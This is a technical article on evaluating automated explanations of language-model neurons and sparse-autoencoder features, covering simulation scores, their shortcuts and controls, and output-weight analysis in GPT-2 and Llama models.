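Lee and colleagues tried changing the prompt's format. The original puts a number after every token, which makes the text hard to read and uses 2,338 tokens per neuron. Their simplest alternative shows the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations, and uses 959 tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the format seems to matter mainly for weaker models.

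The same study suggests that a low score does not prove a description is bad. Five of its authors rated descriptions from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. All the neurons had original scores above 0.35. GPT-4's descriptions from the original prompt received an average rating of 4.4, but such descriptions had an average simulation score of only 0.23 for neurons chosen by the same rule.

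One likely cause is that Lee and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator, because OpenAI didn't give outside researchers access to GPT-4's token probabilities. Picking neurons for their high original scores would also lower the second scores on average, since some of the original scores were high by luck. Bills and colleagues did find that people preferred the higher-scoring of two descriptions, so the score can rank descriptions even if its absolute value is hard to interpret.

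### The limits that OpenAI named

OpenAI lists the length of the descriptions as a limitation, because a short phrase can't capture a neuron that responds to many unrelated things. A neuron might also respond to a single concept that people have no word for, and then no description would get a high score even though the neuron is monosemantic.

Another limitation is that the method describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could be making the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. The description and simulation score would be the same in either case, because neither depends on the neuron's output weights.

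Bills and colleagues did have a second score that involves the model's output. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions, and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

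where D is the average change in the probabilities, measured by a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If using the average changes the probabilities by 0.010 and using the predictions changes them by 0.006, the score is 0.4. This was too expensive to calculate for every neuron, but it agreed well enough with the correlation that the paper mostly relied on the cheaper score. The ablation score does give more weight to activations that matter to the model. It still doesn't reveal what the neuron does to the output, since a description that leads to perfect predictions would score 1 for both kinds of period neuron.

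OpenAI also warned that a description captures only a correlation between the text and the neuron's activation. The method doesn't examine the mechanism that makes the neuron fire, so even a high-scoring description could fail on texts unlike those in the collection. Huang and colleagues later tested the descriptions of some of the best-scoring neurons and found high error rates.

OpenAI produced the published data by running GPT-2 with a slightly different version of GELU from the original, an error it found in August 2023, according to the project notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*. In GPT-2 small, this changed the typical activation by 0.009, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. Errors this small are unlikely to change the description of a neuron that regularly reaches activations of 2 or more. According to the same notes, OpenAI's descriptions for GPT-2 small, added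 in July 2023, come from a slightly different method, so their scores aren't comparable with those for GPT-2 XL.

### A trained explainer and a trained simulator

Choi and colleagues, at the interpretability lab Transluce, kept OpenAI's overall design but replaced most of its parts. They described the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using the version Meta trained to follow instructions. These neurons are gated, so they described each one's positive and negative activations separately. The two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one neuron activates most positively on phrases like "east coast" and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

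The most effective change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, five attempts produced these scores:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability or reliability | 0.08 |

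A method that writes only one description would have failed on this neuron four times out of five. The neuron has a simple pattern, so the failures were due to the explainer. Some of the neurons that GPT-4 described badly in GPT-2 XL may also have simple patterns that it missed.

Scoring 25 or 50 candidates for every neuron with a large simulator would have cost too much. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a small one, starting from Llama 3.1 8B itself, to output an activation from 0 to 10 for every token directly. To train the explainer, they had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it further on the highest-scoring ones. With 50 attempts, the trained explainer reached a score that the untrained one would need about 150 to match. It wrote 25 descriptions per neuron for the final database, and the whole project cost about $21,000,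 or 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the language model's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The model's description scored higher on 75 of the 100. The expert could check the score and try again, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron. Since the average score keeps rising with the number of attempts, some of the model's lead probably comes from its 25 attempts per neuron.

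The simulator was trained on descriptions by a similar explainer, which might have given the machine another advantage. Choi and colleagues checked this by scoring the same descriptions with a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which was prompted but not trained for the task. The scores dropped to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert. Both scores were therefore about 60% higher with the trained simulator, with no sign that it favored the machine. The machine's descriptions can thus score 0.38 or 0.61, depending on which model makes the predictions.

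The scores of 0.151 and 0.61 are not directly comparable, so they don't show a fourfold improvement in automated descriptions between 2023 and 2024. Choi and colleagues note that they studied a different model with different texts. They also chose the best of many descriptions and scored them on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, whereas OpenAI used five of each. The prompt format is one of the few changes they tested alone, and descriptions scored higher when the prompt marked the active tokens within the text than when it used OpenAI's lists of tokens and numbers. No one has published scores for Transluce's full method on GPT-2 XL, which would be the obvious way to find out how many of that model's neurons have a simple description.

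### Several descriptions for one neuron

OpenAI and Transluce gave each neuron, or each side of a neuron, a single description, which can list several patterns. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that the simulation score rewards such lists. A description that names all five unrelated things a neuron responds to can score as high as a description of a neuron that responds to only one. A high score is therefore evidence that people can describe the neuron's behavior, but it doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic.

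*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates the patterns explicitly. GPT-4o drafts several long descriptions from the top excerpts and splits them into statements of one condition each. A clustering program then groups statements with similar meanings and picks one from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each chosen statement over up to five rounds, producing eight candidates per round and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

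They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They counted about 5 patterns per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and 2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best of up to 40 candidates. To measure this effect in their own method, Choi and colleagues rescored the winning descriptions on new texts, and the two scores differed by about 0.04 on average.

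| Who wrote the descriptions | Model described | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| Human expert (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 70B, prompted | 0.34 |
| Trained GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 70B, prompted | 0.38 |
| Human expert (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B, trained | 0.55 |
| Trained GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B, trained | 0.61 |
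| NeuronScope before rewriting (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B, trained | 0.33–0.46 |
| NeuronScope after rewriting (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B, trained | 0.39–0.52 |

NeuronScope's scores in the table are lower than Transluce's, but the two sets of scores come from different neurons, and each description covers only part of what a neuron does. Liu and colleagues compare their scores only with those of their own method without the rewriting step. They compare NeuronScope with Transluce's method only through examples, which don't always favor NeuronScope.

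The older method described one neuron in layer 5 as representing US city names in the context of universities or other institutions, with examples including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla and Pullman. NeuronScope gave three descriptions of the same neuron: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any towns in the world. These describe the same idea with increasing breadth. The cities in the older description are all college towns, so "American college towns" would probably be better than any of the three. Five patterns counted for a neuron therefore aren't necessarily five unrelated concepts.

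The splitting can also lose a pattern. The first draft for another neuron began with words like "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation, and three involve comments or the "#" sign in computer code.

NeuronScope's rewriting step uses the neuron's score as feedback, but GPT-4o doesn't design new texts to test its guesses. OpenAI's earlier revision step included a simple form of this testing, and the agents that wrote Goodfire's neuron descriptions in 2026 can test their guesses on new texts repeatedly.

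### A stricter language for descriptions

English is often too vague for the job. Huang and colleagues use the example "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003 themselves. They suggest that a formal language might be better. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one after going through thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand. It has three basic elements:

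- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

A description can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, mark an element as optional or require a context. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a politician's last name after a title. With a political context added, a description of color words would still match "Green Party" but not "green apple".

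Boggust and colleagues tested the language on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B rather than on neurons, because they expected features to be easier to describe. They also used measures other than the simulation score, mostly newer ones that take less compute. In one of these, called detection, a model gets the description and decides whether the feature is active in each passage, instead of predicting a number for every token. EleutherAI's version of this test draws the active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, which avoids the simulation score's dependence on top examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses the simulation score, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator.

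In these tests the formal descriptions were about as accurate as English ones. On all three sets of features, they did better than descriptions from an OpenAI-style prompt at one task, in which a model writes new texts from the description and the test is whether those texts activate the feature more than random texts do. The comparison with that prompt also involves a different format and ten examples instead of five, so the formal language may not explain the whole improvement.

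The formal descriptions were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 for the OpenAI-style prompt and 139 for a newer English prompt. They were also more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues described the same feature several times from different samples of text, the formal descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the OpenAI-style prompt and never for the newer one. This test favors a small vocabulary, since two English sentences can mean the same thing in different words. But exact matches help find duplicates among thousands of features, which is hard to do with free text.

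The stricter form also makes it possible to count the elements in a description. In both models, features in later layers needed descriptions with more elements, and more of those elements were categories rather than particular words. Geva and colleagues had found a similar shift in neurons.

In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a description of a feature and wrote three phrases that should activate it and one that should narrowly fail to. They did at least as well with the formal descriptions as with the English ones on 9 of 12 features. One feature responded to times followed by "p.m.", and everyone who saw the formal version included "p.m." in their phrases, while a participant who read the English version took it to mean any time in the evening. The formal version did worse for a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences. Many people who saw `[:field days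 of the week:]` wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature slightly.

All 12 features in that study had accurate descriptions in both forms, so the study doesn't show how well the language would describe a typical GPT-2 neuron. The language can describe a unit that responds to two things, such as clothing and the name Ernest, by joining them as alternatives. For units that respond to many more things, Boggust and colleagues got long strings of alternatives, such as "by", "last", "then" and an opening parenthesis, which they call incoherent.

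## Checks on whether a high score means a true description

A simulation score of 0.8 rests on only ten short excerpts, so it is weaker evidence for a description than it may seem. Some researchers have since tested high-scoring descriptions on new texts. Others have looked for ways to get a good score from a wrong description, or from no description at all.

### New sentences for 300 high-scoring neurons

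Huang and colleagues randomly picked 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a strict claim that the neuron is active on every text that fits the description and on no other text. They counted any activation above zero as active.

A description can fail this test by being too broad, so that some texts fit it but don't activate the neuron. To find such texts, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each one. A description can also be too narrow, so that the neuron is active on texts that don't fit. To find these, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the description. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5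 was unreliable about spelling, so they used a small program for descriptions like "words that start with 'an'".

Three numbers summarize the results for a neuron:

- precision = texts that fit and activate the neuron / all texts that fit
- recall = texts that fit and activate the neuron / all texts that activate it
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the texts that fit a neuron's description did not activate it. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the texts that activated a neuron did not fit its description. The average F1 was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired neurons with randomly chosen descriptions, F1 was 0.00, so the real descriptions contain some information about their neurons.

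The neuron described as "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" was active at "themselves" in "They blamed themselves for the failure" but inactive at "herself" in "She prepared herself for the interview". Descriptions of a word's form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron was about equally active on words for large and small changes, so it probably responds to the size of a change. In 100 descriptions with errors of this type, they found at least six where the neuron also responded to the opposite of what the description named.

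Another neuron, described as "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and when it failed to activate on a day of the week, "on" was missing. But in most of the cases examined, the unexpected texts that activated a neuron were unrelated to its description and had something in common with each other. We would expect this if the neurons were polysemantic and GPT-4 had described only one of their meanings.

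Because every activation above zero counts, the average recall of 0.50 may understate how well the descriptions cover strong activations. A GPT-2 neuron can have a slightly positive activation on many tokens, and a weak activation on an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. The same rule makes it easier for a text that fits the description to count as a success, so the average precision of 0.64 is, if anything, too high.

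Across 300 neurons with simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. A correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, and a neuron scoring 0.8 may still be better described than one scoring 0.1. But the result suggests that among the best-scoring neurons, a higher score doesn't help predict how well a description will do on new texts.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether groups of neurons do better. They trained a simple classifier to predict from several neurons' activations whether a text fits a description. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar descriptions, but it was 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer. A classifier can evidently predict fairly well from neurons whose descriptions are unrelated to the concept, so the 0.73 is less impressive than it would seem on its own.

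The other half of the study changed activations inside the model instead of only observing them, and found even less support for the descriptions.

### Why ten excerpts rarely expose an error

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two measures with a hypothetical neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the test sentences contain "2000" and half contain "2001", the description's precision is 0.5.

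The simulation score would probably miss the mistake. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the description is right. Only an excerpt with "2001" can expose the error, and if a share p of all excerpts contain that word, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the predictions match the activations at every token, so the description gets a perfect score.

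The formula leaves out the possibility that "2001" also appears in a top excerpt. Years often occur together, so "2001" is much more likely to appear there than in a random excerpt. But a single occurrence would barely lower the score. Suppose each top excerpt contains "2000" once, always with the same activation, and "2001" occurs once in the 640 tokens. The simulator then predicts six peaks where there are five, and the score is still 0.91. The score falls below 0.8 only if "2001" occurs at least three times.

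Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this kind of mistake into a general test. They start with a correct description of a unit and a list of the texts that fit it. The "extra labels" test adds random texts until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. The "missing labels" test deletes a random half of the list, which imitates one that is too narrow. A sensible score should fall in both cases. They applied the tests to 18 ways of scoring descriptions, using simulated units and real ones from image and language models, and counted a score as passing if it fell more than 90% of the time.

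An ordinary correlation over evenly drawn texts passed both tests. When they calculated the same correlation on a sample of 25 top texts and 25 random ones, it failed the extra labels test, falling only 60% of the time for real units and 44% for simulated ones. The rarer the unit's activity, the worse it did. The formula for "2001", with 25 random texts instead of five, predicts the results for simulated units almost exactly:

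| Share of texts that activate the unit | Chance that 25 random texts include a wrongly added one | How often the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The failure occurs because the sample doesn't contain the texts on which the description is wrong, not because of the language model that makes the predictions. OpenAI's score used five random excerpts instead of 25, which makes it even less likely to expose a description that is too broad.

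Two of the real sets of units came from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. These units are the model's outputs for the 500 most common tokens, not neurons in the feed-forward layers, and their correct descriptions are known. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation on top and random texts fell in 51% of the extra labels tests and 75% of the missing labels tests. The correlation over all texts fell in 100% and 99% of these tests, respectively.

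The simulated units probably make the missing labels test too easy. They are either fully on or off, so the top texts are a fair sample of everything that activates them. The top texts are not a fair sample for a neuron like the invented chess neuron, whose weaker activations come from other subjects.

Reading only the top-activating examples has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate it with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. The description "animal" fits all three pictures that activate the neuron, so it looks as good as "pet". Checking only the pictures that fit the description makes "dog" look as good as "pet". A score therefore has to count both errors, descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. One such score divides the number of pictures that both fit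 the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

F1 also passed both tests, which supports Huang and colleagues' choice of measure. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because the tests show whether a score reacts to a wrong description and don't assess the quality of the texts or judgments behind the score.

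### How much of the score needs no description

A score can also be too high because something other than the description makes the activations easy to predict. In the December preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such shortcuts in OpenAI's published data. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, each with its description, ten scoring excerpts and GPT-4's predictions, and compared GPT-4 with several other predictors. One was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text.

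| Predictor | What it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The description and the text | 0.160 |
| Jev | The description and the text | 0.197 |
| Jev, wrong description | Another neuron's description and the text | 0.017 |
| Always the middle token | Position in the excerpt | 0.004 |
| The first five excerpts | The order of excerpts in the file | 0.227 |
| Each excerpt's true average | The real activations | 0.288 |

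The fifth predictor uses only the order of the excerpts, not their text or the neuron's description. OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts before the random ones, so the rule predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every token in the rest. It scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. The last predictor uses the neuron's true average activation in each excerpt as its prediction for every token in that excerpt.

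Both rules work because the score pools the tokens of all ten excerpts. A predictor gets credit for knowing which excerpts activate the neuron, even if it has no idea which words in them do. Chen separates this credit from the rest with a standard formula:

score = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the real and predicted excerpt averages is r_b. The correlation within excerpts, r_w, compares the real and predicted activations at each token after subtracting each one's average over the excerpt.

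Suppose there are only two invented excerpts of three tokens each:

| | Excerpt A | Excerpt B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | |
| True averages | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.45 |
| A simulator's predictions | 3, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.88 |

The real activations have an overall average of 1, and their squared differences from it add up to 30. Replacing each activation with its excerpt's average reduces this sum to 6, so η² is 6/30, or 0.2, and η is 0.45. The predictor that uses the true averages has this same score. The simulator does better because it also identifies the right token in excerpt A. Of its score of 0.88, 0.59 comes from differences within excerpts and 0.29 from differences between them.

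A predictor that gives every token in an excerpt the same value can't score above η, so the 0.288 in Chen's results is the highest score such a predictor could get. Comparing GPT-4 with that score is unfair, because reaching it requires the activations that GPT-4 is supposed to predict. The middle-token rule is a fair comparison, since it uses nothing about the neuron, and GPT-4 easily outscores it. The file-order rule falls between these two in fairness. It uses only the order of the data, but OpenAI sorted the data by activation, and GPT-4 wasn't given that order. Chen also thought of this rule after seeing the data.

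An average score of 0.16 or 0.2 can't show that a description identifies the right tokens, because knowing which excerpts are the top ones is enough to reach that score. But the descriptions evidently help to predict the activations, since Jev scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with the wrong ones, and the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored them. A description can also deserve credit for picking out the right excerpts. If a neuron responds to words throughout a recipe, "cooking" is a good description even if it doesn't say which words matter most.

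The split also changes how we should read comparisons between simulators. Jev's lead over GPT-4 was 0.037, of which 0.027 came from between excerpts and 0.010 from within them. Jev had no detectable lead in rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations instead of their size.

The shortcut matters less for the neurons that Huang and colleagues tested. A score of 0.8 is far above the average ceiling of 0.288, so a predictor needs to get many individual tokens right to reach 0.8, unless the neuron's activation is nearly constant within each excerpt. For the neurons they tested, the main problem is the small number of texts that could prove the description wrong.

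Chen found stronger shortcuts in tests that score descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. In one common test, called fuzzing, a language model reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. For 500 features from GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, wrongly marked excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given how many the wrongly marked excerpts have, averaged 96.9% accuracy across the two kinds of excerpt, compared with 83.8% for the language models. But the models don't necessarily use this shortcut. When Chen gave the wrongly marked excerpts the same pattern of marks as the correctly marked ones, the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, didn't change.

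Most of Neuronpedia's excerpts for these features have their peak at the middle token, which gives away its position. In a test planned in advance, Chen had Jev score 49 features both on those excerpts and on new ones cut at random points. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen found no proof that the shortcut changes rankings, and doesn't conclude that published rankings of features are wrong. But the test doesn't prove that the shortcut leaves rankings unchanged either. When Chen planted an artificial position clue in real text, the scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real change in the ranking.

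### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

Even an accurate description may reveal little about what a network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for copies of these models with random weights. In some copies, they replaced each matrix with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. The other copies were the models before any training.

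Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The features of random networks often scored about as well as those of trained ones, especially in the larger models.

Features from a model with random layers can still score well because the layers scramble each token's starting vector in a consistent way, so information about the token survives. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a language model can describe that feature well. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores dropped almost to chance, which confirmed that they depend on this consistency.

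The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer.

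These results are for autoencoder features rather than neurons, and there is reason to think that neurons in a random network would score worse. Training an autoencoder forces its features to be rarely active, even if the underlying network is random. A neuron with random input weights and no bias has a positive pre-activation on about half of all tokens, with no clear gap between the tokens it responds to and the rest. Its activations would be hard to predict from a short description. The gap between trained and random networks was also wider in the smaller Pythia models, and GPT-2 small is closer in size to those than to the larger ones.

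A neuron's description, like a feature's, can be true and score well without showing anything about what the model learned. A GPT-2 neuron that responds to one word may be useful to the model, but its description's high score is not evidence of that, because a feature of an untrained network can also respond to a single word.

### Controls that make a score easier to trust

The easiest control is to score each neuron with another neuron's description, since this requires no new descriptions. Any score that remains must come from the data or from the simulator's general tendencies. In Chen's experiment the score dropped to 0.017, which is a good result. EleutherAI ran a similar comparison by giving its scoring model random descriptions. However, a wrong description can still pass this control. The wrong description "year 2000 and 2001", for example, would easily outscore one about pizza. Swapping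 descriptions only between neurons with similar descriptions would make the control stricter.

Researchers can also report the best score that any rule gets on the same texts without using the description. Chen recommends reporting this with every published score, along with the part of the score that comes from within excerpts. Choosing the texts more carefully removes some of the shortcuts in advance. For example, researchers can cut excerpts at random points so that the peak isn't always in the same place.

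Oikarinen and colleagues suggest another correction for samples with many top texts, which is to reduce those texts' weight to match how often they occur in ordinary text. This removes a bias, but it doesn't help if the sample contains no "2001". The sample would also have to be much larger or include texts chosen because they fit the description.

Running the procedure on an untrained copy of the network shows what score the architecture and the text produce without training. Anyone can easily do this for GPT-2 by replacing the weights with random numbers and recording the activations again. Heap and colleagues chose random numbers with the same spread as the trained weights, which seems sensible because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. If trained neurons score no better than untrained ones, the scores can't be evidence of anything the model learned.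 If they score better, it is worth checking whether the difference comes from abstract concepts or only from neurons that respond to one word.

These three controls compare average scores, so they don't test whether a particular description is right. Testing one description requires near-miss texts, each of which differs from a fitting text in one respect that should matter, or should not matter, if the description is true. The sentences about the negligible and drastic impacts of the pandemic are an example. This test needs no simulator, because running the texts through GPT-2 shows whether the neuron is active. EleutherAI has suggested producing such texts automatically, by replacing the word that activates a feature with a synonym that doesn't, or by having a language model rewrite the context around the word. It also suggested using texts that activate a similar feature, and the same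 approach could work for neurons with similar descriptions.

EleutherAI warned in 2024 that language models were not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept, though this is probably less of a problem with today's models. Generated examples can still be too uniform. A model asked for sentences in which "stop" follows a negative word might use "don't" every time and never "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues add that tests based only on generated texts tend to favor descriptions that are too narrow, because they don't show what else activates the neuron. Huang and colleagues avoided this by combining generated sentences with ordinary text that activated the neuron.

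For the neuron described as "days of the week", four beginnings are enough for a useful set of near misses: "We met on Thursday", "Thursday is", "I found it on Google" and "Google is". If the description is right, the neuron should be active on both mentions of Thursday and neither mention of Google. The errors Huang and colleagues found suggest that it would instead be active on "Thursday" and "Google" only where they follow "on".

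## What a neuron's output weights show that its activations do not

A description of a neuron can pass every test on new sentences without explaining what the neuron does when it is active, as in OpenAI's example of a neuron that activates on periods. A neuron's output weights can often help explain this. They are fixed numbers, so we can study them without choosing texts.

### A push for every token

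GPT-2's last step multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row with the stream gives that token's logit. A neuron adds its activation times its output weights to the stream, so it changes the logits by

change in a token's logit = activation × (token's row · output weights)

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls the part in brackets the token's static score because it doesn't depend on the text. Sorting the vocabulary by static score puts the tokens the neuron promotes most at the top and those it suppresses most at the bottom. The activation only determines how strong these effects are.

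The made-up neuron described earlier had output weights (0.2, 0, −0.4) and an activation of 1.95. Suppose the model has only four tokens, which all start with the same logit:

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Static score | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " an" | (3, 1, −2) | 1.4 | +2.73 | 25% | 85% |
| " the" | (1, 2, 0) | 0.2 | +0.39 | 25% | 8% |
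| " a" | (2, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 25% | 6% |
| " up" | (−1, 0, 2) | −1.0 | −1.95 | 25% | 1% |

For " an", the static score is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 + (−2) × (−0.4), or 1.4. The neuron leaves the logit of " a" unchanged, but the probability of " a" still falls because the logit of " an" rises so much. Only differences between logits matter, so a neuron that raised all four logits by the same amount would have no effect on the probabilities.

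This calculation, often called direct logit attribution, treats the neuron's output as if it went straight to the unembedding matrix. It ignores any effect the output has through later layers. It also ignores the final layer norm, which rescales the residual stream just before the unembedding.

### A neuron that promotes " an"

GPT-2 has to predict " a" or " an" (the space is part of the token) before it has produced the next word. In 2023, researchers found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that matters for this prediction, number 892 in layer 31, counting from 0. Their prompt ended "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. With a lemon tree instead, " a" was more likely than " an". Copying this one neuron's activation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt restored 50% of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Copying the whole layer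 restored 49%.

The neuron evidently promotes " an" directly, since its static score for " an" is far higher than for almost any other token. The experiment alone doesn't show this, because the neuron could have the same effect by lowering " a" or by activating a later neuron that raises " an". On ten million tokens of varied text, " an" was the model's top prediction more often the higher the neuron's activation, and always at the highest activations.

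The neuron activates on the word before " an", such as "picked". These words have little in common, but someone reading the neuron's top-activating examples could find the pattern by looking one token ahead. They still wouldn't know whether the neuron makes " an" more likely, makes it less likely, or does something else where " an" tends to follow.

Output weights don't show what activates a neuron. To investigate this, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. In each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons with the highest static score for any single token. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most. They then multiplied each head's output by the neuron's input weights to measure how strongly that head contributes to activating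 the neuron.

Some attention heads activate a neuron only in particular contexts. One head activates a neuron that promotes "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". A neuron that promotes "number" is activated by one head in text about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and by another in text about passport or account numbers. Its output weights show that it promotes the same word in these contexts, but someone working from its activations might list them as separate patterns and call the neuron polysemantic.

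These examples are clearer than most. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify ten new prompts. The average score was about 0.57, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Switching off a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, which supports the link between head and token. The effect was small, perhaps because other heads do the same job or take it over when one is missing.

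### How many neurons have a readable list

To find out what a typical neuron promotes, Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons at random from each layer of GPT-2 small. Graduate students read the 30 tokens with the highest static scores for each neuron and looked for patterns shared by at least four of them. One neuron promoted words for amounts and units, such as "percent", "yards" and "pounds". Another promoted food and drink, including "coffee", "soda" and "sushi".

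Overall, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same average and spread. The output weights therefore contain readable information, but most of the tokens on a typical list fitted no pattern. The 37% figure probably understates how much is readable, because the lists contain word fragments and rare words without context, and a single list took 8.5 minutes to annotate.

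The lists had 1.1 patterns per neuron in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model from the earlier key-value study. The texts that activate the Wikipedia model's neurons had 3.6 patterns per neuron. The two studies used slightly different rules, but the gap fits the "number" example, where one output serves several contexts.

Geva and colleagues also used the lists to change GPT-2's behavior. They searched for neurons that promote words like "safe" and "thank", which took under five minutes, and held ten of them at an activation of 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity rating of their lists reduced the share only to 52.7%. So the lists are a good guide to what some neurons do, but it helps to have a person choose the neurons.

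### Promoting, suppressing and dividing the vocabulary

Geva and colleagues concluded in 2022 that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. In GPT-2 medium, they looked at the ten neurons in each layer that added the most to the residual stream. When a token lost its place as the top candidate, these neurons' effects on its score averaged close to zero, so it seems to have lost its place because other tokens' scores rose. In the last two layers, however, these neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score.

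Gurnee and colleagues studied this exception more closely by looking at how each neuron's effects are distributed over the whole vocabulary. They used two standard statistics. If z is a token's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then

skew = average of z³
kurtosis = average of z⁴

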